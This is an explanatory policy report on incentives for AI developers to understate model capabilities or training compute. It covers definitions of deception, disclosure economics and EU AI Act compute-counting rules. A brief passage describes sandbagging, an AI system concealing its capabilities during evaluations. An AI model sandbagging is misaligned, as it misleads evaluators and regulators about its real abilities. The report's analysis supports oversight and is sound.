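# Incentives for AI developers to understate capabilities or compute

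## What understating means, and the terms needed to discuss it

AI developers publish claims about how well their models perform on tests, how much computation went into training them, and how much harm they could do in the wrong hands. A developer can gain from making its model seem weaker, or its training run smaller, than it really is. Critics usually suspect the opposite, since an impressive model attracts customers and investment. But some laws put extra duties on models above a certain size, and some developers have promised expensive safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A company that looks very powerful may also attract hostile politicians.

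An *understatement* is a statement or presentation that leads an audience to believe a model's capability or compute is lower than the developer knows or has good reason to think it is. Applying this definition requires some technical terms and care in deciding what counts as misleading.

### Compute, tests and the documents that report them

*Compute* means the chips, software and data centres behind an AI system and, by extension, the amount of calculation they perform. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred million billion billion) in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts. Legislators have set *compute thresholds*,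 above which a developer takes on extra duties, at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

No model has one obvious FLOP count, because developers run many experiments before the run that produces the released model. The research group Epoch AI defines the final training run as the one that produced the released version, which excludes earlier trial runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs of models it released. The choice of what to count can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely used more when experiments are included.

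Capability is also hard to measure. A *benchmark* is a standardised set of tasks used to compare models. The score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by rewording the prompt, adding software tools or allowing many attempts. A model that fails a hacking exercise on one plain prompt may pass it with a code editor and fifty tries. A low score alone therefore does not show whether the model lacks the ability or the testers did too little to elicit it.

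Developers report such results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Many also publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules under which the company will apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability (a *capability threshold*). The same company often writes the framework, runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

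### Misleading and deceiving

A developer understates its capabilities or compute when it leads an audience to believe they are lower than the developer knows or has good reason to think. A low figure that nobody believes does not count, nor does an honest mistake based on decent evidence. The definition does not require intent. If a press officer copies an outdated figure that the company's engineers know is too low, and readers believe it, the company has understated its compute even though nobody planned to.

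Deception is a narrower idea. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Lying, unlike deception, requires an insincere assertion, which Thomas Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* describes as something the speaker believes false or at least does not believe true. Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship" may have been true in the present tense, but he could still use it to suggest that there had never been one. Philosophers call a true statement used this way a *palter*, and palters account for much of the difficulty with AI developers' figures.

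### Five acts that people run together

The clearest case is a **false low figure**, as when a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and reports 9 × 10^25. If those reporting it know it is wrong and want others to believe it, they are lying, and they deceive anyone who does believe it. If someone misplaced a decimal point, the figure is still misleading, but it isn't deceptive because deception requires intent.

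**Favourable counting** means reporting a true number but choosing, among lawful ways of counting, the one that gives the smallest total. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, shows how this could work. At one stage of training, the team tried four settings of the learning rate (how far each step of training adjusts the model), using 256 chips for 36 hours on each, or 36,864 chip-hours in total. If one of the four runs produced the model used in the next stage, a strict final-run count would include only 9,216. The Olmo team described the whole sweep, so readers were not misled. Publishing only the smaller number would be a deliberate choice, but it would be deceptive only if the developer wanted readers to mistake that number for the total. Engineers also have innocent reasons to prefer final-run figures, which are easier to measure and to compare between models.

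**Withholding** means giving no figure or result at all, without suggesting a low one. It is nearly always deliberate, and on its own it is not understatement. American securities law draws a similar line. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil had not discussed a coming international cap on sulfur in shipping fuel in its public offering documents. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors could not sue over a "pure omission" under the anti-fraud rule at issue, though they could sue over a half-truth, a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. Mann's *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts* repeats the Court's illustration: a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake has omitted something, while a child who tells them he had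 dessert has told a half-truth.

The ruling is narrow. A separate statute creates liability for leaving required facts out of the registration statement that a company files when it sells shares, and regulators can still punish omissions that investors cannot sue over. The Court also confined "pure omission" to circumstances that give silence no special significance. If a law required developers to notify the authorities of every model above a threshold, a developer that sent no notice would in effect be telling them that its model fell below it. Philosophers are less lenient than the Court. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion, and some writers would go further and include preventing someone from acquiring a true belief.

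**Not testing** leaves the developer with nothing to report. Developers skip many tests for lack of time or money, so a missing test is weak evidence of a motive to understate. But if a developer skips a test and then assures the public that its model lacks the ability, Carson's definition of deception covers this, because it requires only that the speaker not believe the claim to be true. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of Michael, who has no opinion about the condition of a bridge but persuades Gertrude that it is safe, and thereby deceives her if it is dangerous. Whether the developer has also *understated* the model's ability depends on what other evidence it had. If earlier models came close to the ability and the new one is better at everything related, the developer had good reason to expect more than it admitted.

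The last act, **showing outsiders a weaker version**, does not require a statement. A developer might give external testers a model that refuses dangerous requests, while its own staff use one that answers them. Developers have good security reasons to restrict access, and doing so deceives nobody if the testers know what they have received. It becomes deception when the developer lets them believe they are examining the full model, even if it never says so.

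### Motive, evidence and the model's own behaviour

A developer can have an incentive to understate without acting on it. Two companies may face the same threshold and both report figures just below it, when only one of them has a model that small. To show that the other understated, an outsider needs evidence beyond the incentive, such as an internal document with a higher number, a later correction, or an independent measurement inconsistent with the published figure. Showing deception also requires evidence of what people at the company meant readers to believe.

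Misleadingly low scores can also come from the model itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses *sandbagging* for an AI system that suppresses or conceals its capabilities during an evaluation, so that it appears less capable or less dangerous than it is. A developer that publishes the resulting low score in good faith has been misled too, and has not understated anything by the definition above. That defence is weaker once the developer's own researchers have found signs of sandbagging, because the developer then has good reason to think the true figure is higher.

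### Who is listening

A developer's public statement about capabilities or compute reaches several audiences that want different things. Regulators use the developer's figures to decide which duties apply to it, investors use them to value the company, and customers use them to choose a product. A partner may have a contract whose terms depend on how advanced the developer's models become. Rivals learn what is possible and how far behind they are. Members of the public, some of whom vote, judge whether the company is useful or alarming.

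In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Investors could read this as proof of technical progress, and regulators could read it as a warning. To reassure regulators, a developer could have understated the ability, but that would also have disappointed investors.

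Private channels loosen this constraint because a company can use them to give a government agency details that it keeps from everyone else, or to give the agency less than it tells its own board. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators often have to accept a company's description of its systems at face value, and their power to demand more information is of little use if they do not know that a particular internal model exists.

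### Two hard cases

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms in the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

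This is openly announced withholding, so readers know that there is a finding and roughly what they have not been told. The statement also makes the models look stronger, since very few people have found such weaknesses. The phrase about no immediate threat would be an understatement if the companies knew otherwise, but there is no sign that they did, and US agencies had already described the disclosures in similar terms. Security is enough to explain the missing details. In July 2026, Anthropic reported attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Those attacks affected no system in use, and Anthropic named both algorithms and described the work.

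The days before the joint statement are harder to judge. On the Monday of that week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company said these results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The weaknesses in the joint statement are unrelated to the lattice work and date from "recent months", so Anthropic very probably knew of them by that Monday. A reader that day could have concluded that the lattice attack was the most serious weakness the company's models had found. But Anthropic's comment covered only the lattice results, and its consultation with the government is an ordinary reason to hold back the rest. At most, the comment misled some readers. Cybersecurity experts also struggled to judge the threat from that week's mixed messages,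 and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cryptocurrencies falling sharply while security firms' shares rose sharply.

For the other case, imagine a company called Larch. Its new model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the final training run and another 7.2 × 10^26 in experiments, failed runs and producing training data. Epoch AI estimated about the same proportion for OpenAI's spending. Larch announces, "We trained our model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP." The number is accurate for the final training run, but it is a tenth of the compute Larch used to develop the model.

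An engineer who assumes that such figures always refer to the final run will read Larch's correctly, but a legislator who takes it for the whole effort will think Larch used a tenth of the compute it really did. Larch has understated its compute to the legislator, whatever it intended. If its managers chose the wording because they expected legislators to read it that way, they have paltered. Adding "in the final run, excluding experiments" would remove most of the problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, does roughly this. It puts the cost of training at $5.576 million (2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each) and notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments. A reader who remembers only the dollar figure may still get the wrong idea.

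Now suppose that a regulator asks Larch to report, on a form, all the compute that the law counts towards the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts more than the main training run. If some of Larch's other work also counts and the company still enters 8 × 10^25, the figure on the form is too low, even though the same figure was accurate in the press release.

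## When a company gains by looking weaker: the economics of disclosure

Larch, the imaginary company that published only its final-run figure, could have published no figure at all. Whether that would have served it better depends on what legislators conclude when a company says nothing. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly for sellers who want buyers to think highly of a product, and found that buyers often take a seller's silence as a sign that the product is poor. A company that wants to look weak has the opposite problem, because legislators may take its silence as a sign that it is strong.

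### Why buyers distrust silence

Suppose four companies each sell an AI model. If customers knew how good the models were, they would pay €10 million for Ash's, €20 million for Birch's, €30 million for Cedar's and €60 million for Elm's. Customers know these four values but not which company has which. Each company knows its own value and can prove it for free, and no company can lie.

If all four keep quiet, customers offer each of them the average, €30 million. Elm can do better, so it proves that its model is worth €60 million. The three silent companies' models are worth €20 million on average, and customers cut their offer to match. Cedar then gains by proving that its model is worth €30 million, which lowers the average to €15 million, and Birch gains by proving that its model is worth €20 million. Only Ash remains, and customers know what its model is worth whether it speaks or not.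 Economists call this process *unravelling*.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that buyers can infer what a seller knows even when he has no competitors. Suppose a seller has a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples, and he knows the number. If he says that the box holds at least six, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty. Buyers can work this out without any past dealings with the seller, as long as they understand what he wants.

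In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved the same result for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, tries to sway a decision-maker by choosing which facts to reveal. A seller of quality q can always prove q, so whatever he reports must bring him a price of at least q. Buyers who understand his strategy are right on average, so the average price equals the average quality. Since no quality sells for less than it is worth, none can sell for more without raising the average price above the average quality.

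### When the audience punishes strength

Suppose that, instead of customers, the companies face a regulator that puts heavier burdens on companies it believes are stronger. The same numbers now represent the burden each company would bear if the regulator knew its true strength. If all four keep quiet, each bears €30 million. Ash can reduce its burden to €10 million by proving it is weak, which raises the regulator's estimate for the other three to about €37 million. Birch then does the same, followed by Cedar, and the regulator correctly infers from Elm's silence that it is strong. The same reasoning applies to politicians who target companies that look powerful. Accounting researchers study this pressure under the name "political cost hypothesis".

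With a legal threshold, the process stops earlier. If the duties apply to every model above 25, Ash and Birch prove that they are below the threshold, and the regulator applies the duties to Cedar and Elm. Neither of those two then has any reason to reveal which is stronger. This still counts as full disclosure on Milgrom's definition, which requires only that the company hide nothing relevant to the decision. But a researcher can't learn from it how far ahead Elm is.

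A bigger problem with the reversed argument is that weakness is harder to prove than strength. Grossman's seller can show that he has at least six apples by taking six out of the box, but to show that he has no more than six, he has to let the buyer look inside. Similarly, a developer can prove that its model has an ability by demonstrating it, but a failed test doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because the elicitation may have been weak. To prove that a training run was small, the developer would have to open its records of everything its chips were doing. A regulator that cannot check a low figure has little reason to trust it more than silence, so Ash may be unable to distinguish itself from Elm.

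### Where unravelling fails

Even sellers with good news often withhold some of it. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that AI companies can choose which benchmark results to publish, much as food companies advertise nutritional content when their products are healthy and often omit it when they are not. Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, a decision that press reports linked to benchmarking. Cohere, another developer, explicitly restricts benchmarking in its terms of service.

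Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to detect that the seller is withholding information. He also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the seller's results. The seller then reports the best few, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. A company facing a regulator would instead report its least alarming results, so the regulator should assume that the missing results are at least as alarming as the most alarming one reported.

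**Disclosure can help rivals.** Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the theory in 1983, and his *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) reviews the work that followed. In the earlier example of four companies selling to customers, suppose that proving quality also gives competitors technical information worth €16 million to them. Elm still gains by disclosing, because it keeps €44 million of its €60 million. But Cedar would keep only €14 million by disclosing, compared with €20 million by staying silent with Ash and Birch. Unravelling therefore stops after the first step, and customers can no longer tell the middling company from the worst one.

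If many companies have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100 and those below a cut-off x stay silent, customers pay x/2 for a silent company's product, because that is the average quality of the silent companies. A company exactly at the cut-off earns the same whether it discloses or stays silent, so with a disclosure cost of c, x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c. At a cost of 10, companies below 20 stay silent, and at zero cost every company discloses.

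A company that would like to look weak may also withhold information to avoid helping its rivals. A developer that stayed below a compute threshold through clever engineering, for example, might not want its rivals to know how little compute it needed. Some of the companies that don't disclose their compute to a regulator would then be below the threshold and protecting a trade secret.

**The audience may not know whether the company has the information.** Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back even facts that would not help a rival, such as forecasts of annual earnings. One answer in this line of work is that a silent manager might not have the information. Suppose that 100 companies have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only half of them have tested their product. The 50 untested companies have an average quality of 50. If tested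 companies below about 41 stay silent too, they add 21 companies with an average of about 21, and the whole silent group averages about 41. A tested company below that level does better by staying silent, because the audience then judges it by the group's average. If 90% of companies had tested, the cut-off would fall to about 24, because fewer untested companies would be raising that average.

When the audience is a regulator, the incentive reverses. If half the companies have tested, those that scored above about 59 withhold their results and hope to be taken for companies that never ran the test. I expect this to matter more for capabilities than for compute, because a developer pays for its chips and knows roughly how much compute it used, but may not know whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

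In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, companies withhold less information as investors become more likely to find out whether the companies have it. That gives regulators a reason to ask which tests a developer has run, even if they cannot get the results.

Verrecchia warns that results in this field depend heavily on their assumptions. More competition leads companies to disclose more in some models and less in others. He also mentions a model by Teoh and Hwang in which companies withhold good news and release bad news, because credibility later can be worth more than a good impression now. So a strong company may withhold good news even when no regulator is involved.

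### Two audiences that want opposite news

Developers usually speak to investors and regulators at the same time. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied this situation for *cheap talk*, which means statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. In their model, an audience can believe such a statement if the company gains more by telling the truth than by lying. This comparison counts the company's gains and losses with only that audience when it speaks privately, but with both audiences combined when it speaks publicly.

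Take a company whose model is either strong or weak, with these made-up stakes:

| The model is really | Gain from honesty with investors | Gain from honesty with the regulator | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +€50 million | −€20 million | +€30 million |
| Weak | −€30 million | +€40 million | +€10 million |

Investors cannot believe what the company tells them in private, because a company with a weak model would claim to have a strong one. The regulator cannot believe private claims either, because a company with a strong model would claim to have a weak one. When the company addresses both in public, it does better by telling the truth whether its model is strong or weak, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

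Mutual discipline only works here because the stakes differ between the rows. Suppose the weak company would lose €50 million with investors by being honest and gain €20 million with the regulator. It would then claim to be strong, and neither audience could learn anything from the claim. Mutual discipline requires companies with strong models to care more about investors, and companies with weak models to care more about the regulator. That could be true if the leading developers need huge investments and the small ones cannot afford the extra duties, but there is no general reason to expect it.

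A second audience can also make a developer less honest. A developer might tell a safety agency in private about a dangerous ability, but deny it in public for fear of losing customers. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Their everyday example is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the subject will read it.

Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, models a company that faces a competitor and must raise a fixed sum by selling shares to investors. Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, explains the model step by step. The company privately learns how much demand there is for its product. If investors think demand is high, the company can raise the money by selling a smaller stake. But if the competitor thinks demand is high, it will produce more and reduce the company's profits. Neither audience would believe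 what the company told it privately, but a public statement can credibly place demand within a range, though it can't credibly give the exact figure.

Even this requires the amount the company needs to raise to be neither too small nor too large. When it needs a great deal of money, its wish to impress investors outweighs its other motives and its statements become uninformative. If the competitor is replaced by a regulator, a developer about to sell a lot of shares has less reason to understate in public, but the regulator also learns less from its boasts.

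Experiments offer some support for this idea. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had people play such games in a laboratory and found that adding a second audience changed how the sender communicated with the first. Players also passed on more information in the games where theory allows honest communication. But a second audience's disciplining effect on the sender depends on both audiences hearing the same statement, so private briefings weaken it.

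### When a false figure would pay

The form Larch files with a regulator is not cheap talk, because a false entry can lead to a fine. Suppose the extra duties above a compute threshold cost €10 million, and the maximum fine F is the higher of €15 million and 3% of annual turnover, as in the EU AI Act. If p is the chance of having to pay the full fine, a company that cares only about money gains from understating its compute when p × F is less than €10 million.

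| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Understating pays if the chance of the full fine is below |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | about 67% |
| €500 million | €15 million | about 67% |
| €1 billion | €30 million | about 33% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | about 3.3% |

The duties cost every company the same in this example, while the fine grows with turnover above €500 million. Small companies therefore have a much stronger incentive to understate, although few of them can afford to train a model near the threshold.

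In the example, a company that gets caught pays only the fine. If the regulator also makes it carry out the duties, the small company's break-even chance of being caught drops from 67% to 40%, while the largest company's drops from 3.3% to 3.2%. Losing business because of a damaged reputation would also lower the break-even chance. If the small company would lose €35 million this way, understating pays only when the chance of being caught is below 20%, even if the regulator doesn't make it carry out the duties.

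Smaller fines, by contrast, make understating more attractive. Regulators can often fine less than the maximum. A tenth of the maximum would be €30 million for the largest company, which would raise its break-even chance of detection to 33%. For the small company it would be €1.5 million, far less than the duties cost, so understating would pay even if the regulator were certain to find out.

A company's disclosures also depend on employees whose interests can differ from its own. A manager who could be prosecuted might refuse to sign a false form even when the company stands to gain, and one whose bonus depends on an early launch might sign it even at the company's expense. The engineers and accountants who know the true number would also have to lie or keep quiet. If each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting the lie, and a report always leads to the full fine, four such people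 are enough to make understating an expected loss for the company with €10 billion in turnover. The company with €100 million would need about 110.

Tougher enforcement doesn't always produce more disclosure. In *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) models sellers who must compensate buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. These sellers disclose less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught go up. A plausible reason is that buyers pay more for an asset that comes with a chance of compensation, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the state would not have that effect, so the result applies more to private lawsuits than to the example above.

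### What silence tells an outsider

Suppose half of all models exceed a threshold, and developers publish the compute for 20% of the models above it and 80% of the models below it. Out of 100 models, 40 of the 50 above the threshold have no published figure, and neither do 10 of the 50 below it. So 40 of the 50 models without a figure are above the threshold, and an outsider who sees no figure should raise the probability that a model is above it from 50% to 80%.

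The result comes from the difference between the two publication rates. If developers publish figures for only 20% of models on both sides of the threshold, out of industry habit, that leaves 40 models above and 40 below without published figures. The probability that such a model is above the threshold stays at 50%. If developers publish for 20% above and 30% below, it rises only to about 53%.

The inference also depends on how common large models are initially. With the original publication rates, silence quadruples the odds that a model is above the threshold. If only 10% of models exceed the threshold, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%. A silent developer's model would still probably be below the threshold.

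In practice, outsiders don't know these publication rates, but past behaviour gives some idea of them. If a developer published compute for five models and not for the sixth, its silence is more informative than that of a developer that never published. However, if all its competitors stopped publishing in the same month, a shared worry about rivals or lawsuits becomes a better explanation.

Developers may also publish to prevent stricter regulation. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, found that firms in their model disclose more when they face the threat of stricter rules, mostly just enough to prevent them. Often only some of the firms need to disclose more, and the others can free-ride. A developer that stays silent while its competitors publish may be relying on their disclosures to prevent regulation, whatever the size of its model.

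A published low figure needs similar care. Of the 100 models in the first example, developers published figures for 10 above the threshold and 40 below it. If they had falsely reported 5 of those 10 as below the threshold, the outsider would see 45 low figures, and 5 of them, or about 11%, would be wrong.

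## Legal compute thresholds and what has to be counted

The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose AI model's training compute passes a set threshold. The rules on which computation to count affect how much room a developer near the threshold has to arrive at a low total.

### What changes above 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a model as a *systemic-risk model* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge in advance, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its *cumulative training compute*, which covers more than the main training run, is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

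Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if the model is classed as a systemic risk, so crossing the threshold adds more duties for them than for other developers.

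*Article 52* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires a developer to give notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials intend to apply this rule, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Developers plan large training runs and allocate chips to them in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must give notice within two weeks, even though the model does not exist yet. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the model's compute for the rest of the model's life.

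*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, suggests that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that they will exceed the threshold. A company that notifies months after training ends would therefore need a good explanation for the delay.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers, up to 3% of turnover for a large company. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, it can *designate* the model, placing it in the systemic-risk class by its own decision. The duties then apply from the day the model passed the threshold, so the developer may already have broken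 several of them.

The Commission can also designate a model that never passed the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case the duties start only when the developer learns of the decision, so a developer whose total is truly below the threshold gains time. Understating the total gains time only until someone, possibly an employee, reveals it. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, now has a whistleblower channel through which people who work with a developer can report violations securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

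Whether a model belongs to the class depends on its capabilities, but the duty to notify currently depends only on compute, apart from a related rule for companies that modify somebody else's advanced model. Suppose a developer finds a much more efficient training method and matches the best models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. On the Commission's reading, its model immediately belongs to the class and the developer has the extra duties, but it doesn't have to send a notice. The developer could report its compute accurately and still gain by understating the model's capabilities.

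A transitional rule also gives developers a reason to understate how new a model is. Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. A developer could therefore gain time by presenting a major advance as an update to an old model. The new compute would count towards the old model's total, but that would make no difference if the old model was already above the threshold.

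### Arguing that a model is weak

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue, with its notice, that the model is an exception and should stay out of the class. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission accepts the argument only if it manifestly calls the presumption into question.

The European Commission's conditions for an exemption push developers towards arguing that their models are weak. The Commission rejects safeguards as grounds for an exemption, since the developer still has to maintain them. A developer has a better chance if it argues that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the training techniques. Officials also consider how far the model exceeds the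 compute threshold. A total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP makes a better case than 5 × 10^25, so a low count can help even a developer that admits to exceeding the threshold.

Weak elicitation would also help the developer, because it produces genuine scores far below what the model can do. Submitting those scores is understatement if the developer has good reason to expect that more effort would produce much higher ones.

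Several things limit the gain. A weak argument does not delay the extra duties, because they continue while the Commission considers it. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the information was misleading or substantially incomplete, it can reverse the decision. It can also read the benchmark results that the company publishes for customers, and a company that advertises its model as among the best in the world would find it hard to argue otherwise.

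The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models. Some companies may want their models on it, because a listing amounts to official confirmation that a model is among the most advanced. The incentive to claim that a model is weak is probably strongest for developers that compete on price or openness and do not need that reputation.

### What a developer has to count

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. An annex to the guidelines applies this rule to some common techniques. *Synthetic data* is training material that an AI model produced. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger, "parent" model. A *reward model* scores the answers of the model being trained, and that model learns to produce answers that score well.

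| Activity | Developers count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Generating data that is not public, including samples they discard | Generating data that is publicly accessible; failed experiments in generating data |
| Use of other models | Training any model whose parameters they merge into the new one or use as its starting point | Training the parent model in distillation; training reward models and other auxiliary models |
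| Other work | Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters | Evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and research that helps only through the lessons people learn |

Larch, the imaginary company that used 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP outside its final run, would have to count the part that produced non-public training data but could leave out most of its experiments. Leaving out evaluations also makes sense because, if they counted, a developer near the threshold could stay below it by testing less.

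The hardest distinction to enforce is between discarded samples and failed experiments. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100, but it can leave them out if it abandons the experiment and throws them all away. A developer might also generate ten batches, train on one and call the other nine failed experiments. Whether that is honest depends on what the engineers were trying to do, and an outsider would need their records to find out.

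Distillation lets a developer leave out even more compute. A developer could spend 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model, then train a smaller model with 50 billion parameters to imitate it, using 20 trillion *tokens* (the word fragments in which developers measure text). Training the smaller model takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer can leave the large model's training out of the smaller model's total, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from that training. If the large model generates non-public training text, the compute used to generate that text does count.

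A narrower rule that counted only the steps that change a program's parameters would miss far more. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, so the narrower rule would have counted about 0.2% of the total. They recommend counting such self-play, but warn that every definition gives developers an incentive to find designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose.

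The Commission describes two ways to estimate compute. For the most common kind of large language model, a developer can use

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

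where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak it achieves on average. Take 5,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. If they run for 42 days at 50% of their peak, the total is about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. At 56% it is just over 10^25. A small change in assumed utilisation can therefore move a model across the threshold, and a developer that did not log utilisation carefully has some choice about what to assume.

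Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If one method gave 9.0 × 10^24 and the other 1.4 times as much, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission instead lets developers choose any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer that runs both calculations and files the lower figure may be within the rules, but only if it believes that figure is the better estimate.

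The first revision of the Act appears to have left these rules unchanged. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that mainly addresses missing technical standards and national enforcement. The European Commission's edition of the Act dated July 27, 2026 marks amended passages, and none are in Article 52. In May 2026, the Commission's official download page for the counting rules, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the original version of July 18, 2025.

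### A model close to the line

A hypothetical developer, Rowan, trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Rowan uses another 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to generate non-public synthetic data and 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP for *post-training*, the later stages that refine the model's behaviour and skills.

| What Rowan includes | Estimate | True total if the estimate is off by up to 30% |
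|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and post-training | 9.8 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training, post-training and synthetic data | 1.08 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.40 × 10^25 |

Rowan has to count all three, so its model is over the threshold and it has to notify. Without the synthetic data, the model would be below the threshold.

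The 30% margin allows for honest error in an estimate, but it does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer whose best estimate is 1.08 × 10^25 has to notify even though the true total might be lower. The margin also makes a dishonest estimate hard to expose, because any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total on either side of the line. If Rowan's engineers privately believe the total is 1.08 × 10^25 and the company acts on 9.8 × 10^24, it has understated its compute, but an inspector who measured the total perfectly would still find the company's figure within the permitted error. Internal emails or an earlier draft of the calculation would be better evidence of the understatement than the measurement.

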